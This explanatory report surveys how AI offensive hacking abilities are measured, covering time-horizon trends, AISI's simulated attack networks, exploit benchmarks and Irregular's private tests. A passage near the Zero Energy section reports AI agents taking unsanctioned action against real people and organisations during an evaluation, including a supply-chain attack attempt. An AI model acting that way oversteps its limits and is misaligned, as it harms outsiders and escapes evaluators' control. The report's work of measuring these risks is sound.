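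*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour for AI agents, ten times the figure from the previous study, which was published the same year. It used results from Cyber Apocalypse, a live capture-the-flag competition in March 2025 for which 8,129 human teams registered, and measured task length by the effort of a median participant. Two AI teams entered four agents, and the best agent finished in the top 10%.

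Much of this difference probably comes from the human solving times. Some hacking benchmarks, including Cybench, use the fastest team's time for each puzzle. When hundreds of teams compete, that time can be far below what a typical expert would need, so it understates both the puzzle's length and the ability of a model that solves it. When a reader raised this problem on the forum LessWrong, Peters agreed. He had used those times as the main reference point for his other capture-the-flag estimates, and he thought this might be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

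By November Peters was planning a larger study with Jack Payne. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists weaknesses of his first study, including its human completion times and its limit of one attempt per task for each model. The work led to the founding of Lyptus, which Peters describes as a not-for-profit AI safety research group in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

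Lyptus published its study in spring 2026. Clark (2026) lists the study's seven benchmarks in *Import AI 452*: CyBashBench, NL2Bash, InterCode CTF, NYUCTF, Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The first two consist of short command-line exercises. The final set had 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts helped calibrate the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a two-million-token budget.

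That is much longer than six minutes. Peters' original trend would put the best models of February 2026 at a horizon of around 20 minutes. Lyptus measured about nine times that, probably mostly because of new human completion times and other changes in the method. The doubling time changed little, from about 5 months to 5.7. Lyptus tested models back to GPT-2 on the new scale, so the change of scale did not create a false jump in its trend.

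The Lyptus figures also depend heavily on the starting date. The doubling time is 9.8 months measured from 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds, but 5.7 months measured from 2024. The early part of the longer trend presumably depends on the short command-line exercises, since GPT-2 could hardly have solved anything else, while the recent part depends on puzzles and flaws in real software. The 9.8-month figure therefore combines progress on rather different kinds of work.

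| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | About five years | 50% | 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
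| AISI, from METR's data | Software | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | Hacking | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | Hacking | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

The three estimates that cover only 2024 onwards range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, and none includes Mythos Preview. They are more useful than the longer trends to a government that wants to know how quickly a test or threshold will go out of date. They suggest that the best models' horizon was growing at least fourfold a year even before the jump in April.

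Lyptus also found that raising the token budget from two million to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. On the 5.7-month trend, that increase would take about ten months. Two evaluators could therefore test the same model on the same tasks and report horizons that far apart, just because one allowed five times as many tokens. Because of this effect, the Lyptus researchers think their trend still understates the rate of progress.

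Contamination could have the opposite effect, making the horizon appear to grow faster than it does, because Lyptus drew on public benchmarks and newer models may have seen more of the published solutions in training. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which should also make them harder to memorise. AISI nevertheless found a slightly shorter doubling time than Lyptus, which is some evidence that memorised answers are not driving the trend.

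Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in the Lyptus study. That is also the doubling time for time horizons since 2024, so the best open model at any moment had roughly half the horizon of the best closed one. AISI found a similar lag of four to five months on its narrow suite, although it compared different models on different tasks.

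## Simulated networks at AISI

AISI's longest self-contained hacking task would take an expert 12 hours. To test longer attacks, it built two cyber ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. No model had completed either before April 2026, and by May a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both. AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every run that finished.

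### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts without any login details, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find weak points, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI planted this route when it built the network, so evaluators can count how many steps each run completes.

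*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the set-up. The model works in Linux with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. No model can read that much text at once, so the software condenses earlier parts of the record during the run. The 32 steps form nine milestones, which the study uses to score partial progress.

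Cooling Tower has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The model has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the industrial part. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the IT systems when AISI first tested them. AISI therefore warned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

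Each range is a single long task, so ten attempts at The Last Ones measure how reliably a model gets through that one network. A model that succeeds every time might still fail on a network with a different layout.

### Results from April to July 2026

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each completion rate.

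| Reported | Model | Completed runs | 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 |
| Around 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | About 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Not stated |
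| July 2026 | Two leading US models, unnamed | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 31–83% and 40–89% | 28.5 (leading US models) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 17 |

The May results for Mythos Preview come from a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. A test result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, and a developer may later deploy a stronger one under the same name.

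The July figures come from a test that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran jointly on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but did not name them. They may include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released that summer. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint had also scored 6 of 10, so one of the two best results may date from May.

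OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests it could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

A few complete runs raise the step averages a good deal. Mythos Preview's average of 22 in April includes three runs of 32 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview seems to have usually stalled not far beyond the older model, but it sometimes got past that point and then completed all 32 steps. By July the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, so a better model could gain at most 3.5.

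### How much ten attempts can settle

With so few attempts, the simple standard error used above for benchmarks with many tasks is unreliable. It would even give an interval of zero width for a model that fails every time. The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the range is roughly 11% to 60%, so ten attempts are too few to tell whether the model would complete The Last Ones one time in nine or more than half the time.

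The interval for 6 of 10 is 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. The jump between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could therefore be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one did not, and this is some further evidence of a real improvement.

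If the observed rates of 30% and 60% stayed the same with more attempts, AISI would need about 20 attempts per checkpoint for the difference to be statistically significant. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so ten more runs would cost about $850. Testers' limited time with unreleased models may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

The change in GPT-5.5's score from 2 of 10 to 3 of 10 is too small to interpret. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint were indistinguishable on completed runs alone, and their step averages were also close. The best US models completed 6 or 7 runs of 10 while Opus 4.6 completed none, so their success rates very likely differ.

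### Self-contained tasks by difficulty

AISI also tests models on its narrow suite of capture-the-flag tasks, which numbered 95 when it evaluated GPT-5.5. The two levels between the easiest and expert levels are apprentice, which corresponds to one to three years of experience, and practitioner, which corresponds to three to ten.

Most of these levels no longer separate the best models. According to The Decoder, every current frontier model had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at practitioner level. The models still failed some expert tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error.

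AISI had given Mythos Preview a higher expert score, 73%, only a few weeks earlier. Neither The Decoder nor Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains the change, but a single task could account for it. The four later scores correspond to 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. On the same tasks, 73% would be 77 successes, five more than Mythos Preview's later 72, and solving one more task on every attempt would add five.

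A fresh set of runs, a correction to the scoring of one task, or a small change in the suite could produce such a difference. AISI does change the suite, which had grown to 96 tasks by July. The newer checkpoint is a less likely explanation, because AISI described that checkpoint's cyber results as stronger. The 68.6% figure is better for comparison with GPT-5.5 because it comes from the same evaluation as GPT-5.5's score.

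The length of a task does not fully explain why models fail at expert level. GPT-5.5 failed 29% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, although it could solve all six of AISI's longest tasks. If both results come from the same suite, the failures were on tasks that take an expert less than eight hours.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI measures the gap by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and comparing their release dates.

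The lower end of the estimate comes from the narrow suite, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new.

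AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence for the size of the lag because it has few of them. It also cannot tell from the step counts whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a plan going over such a long task. If planning is the problem, general improvements in AI agents could narrow the gap without special training in hacking.

Kimi K3's results came a few days later. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months before, so it falls within AISI's range. CAISI noted that completing The Last Ones was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models", since four closed models had done it in earlier tests. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who could use it to make ten independent attempts on such a network without being stopped would have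 a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. While only closed models have a given ability, their developers can monitor users, block requests or withdraw the models. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, it permanently loses these options, and others can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

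### What the first two ranges leave out

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. These omissions make the ranges easier and affect how well they can compare models. A model that fails can try something else until its tokens run out, and a careless attack receives the same score as a stealthy one if both complete the same steps. AISI therefore warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the most capable models or to measure trends. The average of 28.5 steps in July suggests this was already happening.

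Other researchers found similar problems in the spring. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several simulated networks without defenders, and their success rates ranged from 41% to 100%. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 defend two of the networks. On one, which had 15 machines, the attackers compromised none. On the other, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attackers needed.

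An active defender can make a range much harder, but the effect differed greatly between these two networks. Because the attacker's score also depends on how good the defender is, evaluators would have to use the same defender to compare models from different years, but an AI defender from 2026 might soon be too weak for a realistic test.

Penalties for alerts would probably lower scores too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) ran six frontier AI systems on realistic networks and found that they often set off decoys meant to catch intruders and left other warning signs. Their results also varied between runs, which is another reason to be cautious about scores based on a few attempts.

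### Zero Energy

AISI designed its newer ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. This network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

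The company's corporate, management and research systems each have a separate structure for accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no account on the company's Windows systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models this goal and no further guidance.

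| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a run that would have given GPT-6 Astra a twelfth result, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

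The dozen attempts here are more conclusive than the ten on The Last Ones because the outcomes were so one-sided. By the same formula, 12 successes in 12 attempts give an interval of 76% to 100%, and 11 in 11 give 74% to 100%. Sol's failures are also consistent with OpenAI's statement in July that the model could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. AISI said the two newer models' results supported OpenAI's decision to rate their cyber capability "Critical".

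The models also used methods that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had planted no route through the network, so the models could not succeed just by recognising a prepared weakness.

AISI's technical report lists several reasons for caution. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended and let them skip an early stage of the attack. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. These faults probably made the range easier, but it cannot have been easy, because Sol presumably faced the same network and failed every time.

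Other differences from a real company could make Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack. It is small and has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them for logins and security. It also has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a real network. Users and old systems often give attackers a way in, so their absence may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than many real targets of its size.

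Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy has defensive tools, but there is still no person or AI system responding to alerts. In April, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. A security team that noticed GPT-6.2 Astra during a 15-hour attack might have cut off its access, but the test does not measure how often that would happen.

The new range does not tell the best models apart either. The success rate rose within two generations of models, from 0% of Sol's runs to 100% of the GPT-6 Astra runs that finished. The range was therefore saturated the first time AISI used it on the Astra models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

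The top two models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's median time and cost about 40% as much. David Slater of Armadin had asked for this kind of measurement when he criticised the public benchmarks in July. Cost per solved run can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, so it may remain useful for longer. But it depends on what the developer charges for tokens, so a price cut would look like a gain in skill. The number of tokens would be a better measure, though models differ in how much computation they need for each token.

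AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test those of other developers. Adding active defenders would be the obvious next step in making the range harder, but RAND warns that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

More capable models also make the tests riskier to run. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI disclosed the incident and later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other people depend on. In October, AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

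## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: tests built on harder software flaws

ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two benchmarks released in May 2026, still clearly separated the best models in the middle of the year. Both start from a known flaw in widely used software and require a working exploit, whereas CyberGym only requires the model to crash the program. Claude Mythos Preview led the first results on both. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, and OpenAI had rebuilt that test with newer flaws.

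When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, no public exploit benchmark was difficult enough to test the model, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The company instead had the model look for zero-days and build exploits for them, which showed what it could do but gave no score to compare with other models.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8's maintainers have fixed all of them. The model receives the source code from before the fix, the fix itself and a short description of the flaw, but no example of an input that triggers the flaw. V8's usual defences stay on, including a sandbox meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

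A model earns credit for partial results. Lee and Brumley divide the path to a complete exploit into 16 capabilities on five levels, the highest being the ability to run code of the model's choosing. For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
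|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 13 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Gained some control outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only complete exploits had counted, every model except Mythos Preview would have scored zero. The ladder shows that Opus 4.7 was well ahead of GLM-5.1 and that most of the stronger models got no further than the sandbox.

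These are the best results from three attempts per flaw, each limited to 300 turns (a turn is one round of reasoning and one action). Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time or money because developers' prices and server speeds differ. Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average, or about $25,000 for all 123. In a second set-up, the software reminded the model to keep going or to wrap up. Cheng and colleagues count 21 flaws on which Mythos Preview ran its own code in at least one of the two set-ups. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw in the original study, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software.

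A program grades every submission, without a human or AI judge. It runs each one three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit. The program confirms what an exploit achieves but not which flaw it used. The benchmark also leaves out two things a real attacker would need: an exploit that works when the exact software version is uncertain, and a way past the victim's security software.

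### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* covers far more software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 come from 161 ordinary open-source projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model gets an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it doesn't get the fix. It has two hours and one attempt.

Scoring is all or nothing. The model has to retrieve a secret string that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. An AI judge then checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw, because old software often contains others that are easier to exploit. The standard defences are off by default. To measure their effect, the researchers switched them on and repeated the tasks each model had solved.

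| Model | Exploits, defences off | Share of 898 tasks | Exploits, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 1% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is too large to be luck. It solved 66 tasks that GPT-5.5 did not, while GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the two were equally good, a difference of 37 would be nearly four standard errors from zero. But GPT-5.5 solved more of the Linux kernel tasks, 22 to Mythos Preview's 12, so the overall ranking depends partly on the mix of software.

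Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 also depends on the judging. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string 226 times, only 16 more than GPT-5.5's 210. The rest of the lead arose because judges rejected 90 of GPT-5.5's exploits and 69 of Mythos Preview's for using the wrong flaw. For most models, two AI judges scored every success, and people settled disagreements. Only the Claude-based judge scored Mythos Preview, and it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 unrelated exploits when experts checked it. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not count, which would still leave it most of its lead.

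The two-hour limit probably makes the strongest models look less capable than they are. When the researchers allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. The models were also tested without the filters that ordinary users face. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before its first action.

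### ExploitGym's hidden ceiling

Many software flaws cannot be used to run code, however skilled the attacker. ExploitGym includes such flaws, and nobody knows exactly how many, because the researchers do not have a working exploit for every task. The runs in the original study, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 different tasks in total, so at least 27% of the flaws were exploitable.

ExploitGym's researchers told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited with the defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint, 65%, to estimate that about 584 tasks can be solved. By that estimate, Mythos Preview solved 27% of the solvable tasks with its 157 successes, compared with 17% of all tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 21% with its 120. This problem affects ExploitBench less because it uses flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable.

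This uncertainty did not matter in May, when the best model scored far below any plausible maximum. Epoch AI found that its conclusions held for any maximum of 50% or more. The uncertainty matters a great deal for scores closer to the maximum, because a model that scores 60% might have solved every exploitable task or missed one in seven.

### Epoch AI's combined index

In June Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

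Such a lead had been hard to see because large differences in ability produce only small differences in score on saturated tests. Epoch AI adapted the method of its general capabilities index, which treats a model's score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of its ability, almost flat near the top. If a new model had ten times its predecessor's odds of solving any given task, it would score 99% on an easy test where its predecessor scored 90%, and 53% on a hard test where its predecessor scored 10%. The improvement in ability is the same, but on a 40-task benchmark the gap between 90% and 99% could easily be luck.

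Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, for example, tied at 100% on Cybench after Anthropic corrected its grading, but solved 15 and 157 tasks respectively on ExploitGym. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare them.

Testers had also compared different versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some early results came from an internal checkpoint about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April.

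Much of Mythos Preview's lead in the index comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench is Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. Epoch AI took most SCONE-bench scores from a version with 405 contracts, but its 100% for Mythos Preview appears to come from a later version with only 12 exploits. The later version might be easier or harder, so it is unclear whether the mismatch inflates the model's score.

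### GPT-6 Astra and later models

In September OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the perfect score, which the model reached even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. An appendix added on 22 September gives results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with restricted access, which scored 48.5% on ExploitGym according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

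| Model | ExploitBench | Rebuilt ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | – | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards | – | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.7% | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 43.4% | 0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | – | – | 48.5% |

Results on ExploitBench rose from 18 complete exploits to a full score in under four months. Part of the rise comes from the scoring, because OpenAI counts the best of five attempts and the original study used three. Astra can therefore score 100% without succeeding on every attempt.

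OpenAI also thinks contamination may have inflated the result. Despite its perfect score, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw on one task, CVE-2023-6702, and instead used a different known flaw that it recalled from memory. ExploitGym has a judge to reject such cases, but ExploitBench has no equivalent check. Mythos Preview, an older model, had built an unusually reliable exploit for CVE-2023-6702 in the spring, using an approach that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex.

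Published scores for a single model also vary. The Decoder gives Mythos Preview an average of 9.90 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 62%, while Penligent, a security company, cites an OpenAI table that puts it at 74.2%. The lower figure averages over attempts and the higher one probably takes the best of several. Penligent also cites 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol from that table, five points below the model's score in OpenAI's September table. OpenAI changed its scoring and test infrastructure between the two tables. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than five points apart on the benchmark, so a change of that size could reverse their order.

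Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, but the researchers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws are exploitable. On that estimate, Astra completed between 61% and 71% of the attainable tasks, or about 65% if 65% of the flaws are exploitable.

This calculation needs adjusting because OpenAI ran a revised edition of the benchmark, which has 869 tasks, 29 fewer than the original, and keeps the model offline throughout. OpenAI also capped tokens instead of time. If all 29 missing tasks were unexploitable, the attainable share rises to 67%, and Astra solved 63% of the attainable tasks. If all 29 were exploitable, it solved 66%. The missing tasks therefore hardly affect the estimate, assuming OpenAI left the defences off, as is the benchmark's default.

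The longer runs mean the results can't be compared fairly with Mythos Preview's 17% in May. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, had already scored 39.5% in June. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* gives ordinary GPT-5.5 a score of 25.95% in the same comparison, almost double its 13% in the original study, but CyberMaterial attributes the 25.95% to an earlier version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. If The Executive Brief is right, changing the set-up raised GPT-5.5's score about as much as a new generation of models would.

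GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% would be about 75% of the attainable tasks. The score also rules out a ceiling much below half of all tasks, which the 239 tasks solved in the original study did not. ExploitGym still has room above the best model, but considerably less than the raw score suggests.

Cheaper and more specialised models are catching up with the first results. MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview, a security model built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 211 tasks (24.3%), according to *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), a promotional article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. That is 54 more than Mythos Preview solved in May, though the test conditions probably differed. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 solved 105 and 130 tasks under two time budgets, which it adjusts for each model's speed. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's launch, warns that such counts cannot be compared with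 OpenAI's percentages.

### Refreshing a test with recent flaws

OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it rebuilt ExploitBench with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) introduced the new edition two days before the launch. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test.

According to noze, the fall from 100% to 39% shows how much of the earlier saturation was due to the test. But besides changing the age of the flaws, OpenAI added official releases of the Chrome browser as targets, and some flaws in the new edition may not be exploitable at all under the test's conditions. The 39% may therefore be a large share of the highest attainable score, as with ExploitGym.

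The rebuilt test also measures only how often a model runs its own code, with no credit for partial results, which can lower scores considerably. In the early results, GPT-5.5 earned 34% of the available points on the original ExploitBench but reached the top of the scale on only two flaws, or 5%. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's fall from 78.5% to 5.5% could also be due to this difference in scoring.

Astra had already earned the top score on every old flaw, so the loss of partial credit cannot explain the drop in its score. The number of attempts might explain some of it. With 20 flaws, a best-of-several score could only be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% must be an average over attempts. All the published scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit ten runs per flaw. Astra could have averaged 39% and still exploited well over half of the flaws at least once. The drop therefore doesn't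 measure contamination. To isolate its effect, OpenAI would have to score old and new flaws of similar difficulty in the same way.

Testing models on new flaws prevents them from relying on memorised answers, but it does not guarantee that a test is hard. When Anthropic refreshed SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported after its models' training data ended, Mythos Preview succeeded on all of them, so the new edition could not measure further improvement from the start. Keeping test material private does not guarantee difficulty either. OpenAI also uses SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test built from 19 privately developed programs to avoid contamination. Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

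Scores from a refreshed test also can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If another edition of 20 flaws appears in December and a new model scores 50% on it, nobody can tell whether the model is better than Astra or the flaws are easier. Sampling alone gives a score of 39% on 20 flaws a standard error of up to 11 points. Scores on two editions of that size might have to differ by 30 points to show a real change. A government that set a threshold as a score on one edition would need to reset it for the next.

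Evaluators can connect two editions by running the same older models on both, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this works only if the test conditions suit the older model. OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% score to the 300-turn limit and says the model scored 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the first figure and a little over three times the second.

Scores differ even for the same model on the same edition. Astra's score was 39.0% at launch, but the September appendix to the system card gives 31.5%. If each figure comes from 200 runs, chance could explain the gap. The launch figure is also the highest from any level of reasoning effort, and choosing the highest score tends to favour a lucky result.

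The edition is also private, so other developers cannot run their models on it. Publishing it would carry some risk, because many computers take months to receive fixes and attackers can exploit recent flaws until then. An evaluator who wants to rule out recall also has to collect new flaws for each generation of models, check how many can be exploited, and rerun the older models.

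## Irregular's private tests and the cost of building new ones

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, keeps the tasks in its hacking tests private. Its main suites are CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish, and FrontierCyber, which tests models against real software and devices. Around its launch in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 59% of its runs on CyScenarioBench and solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, so a more capable model could still score higher on both.

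### CyScenarioBench

According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, each scenario starts from a real cyber incident. Irregular works out what decisions the attackers faced and turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated organisation around the tree. The simulations include simulated employees, some more wary than others, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. AISI's first two ranges lacked such tools.

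Irregular built the suite because models often did well on single tasks but could not put them in the right order or recover from their own mistakes. The score is the share of runs a model completes in full, so a run that stalls just before the end gets zero, the same as one that fails at the first step.

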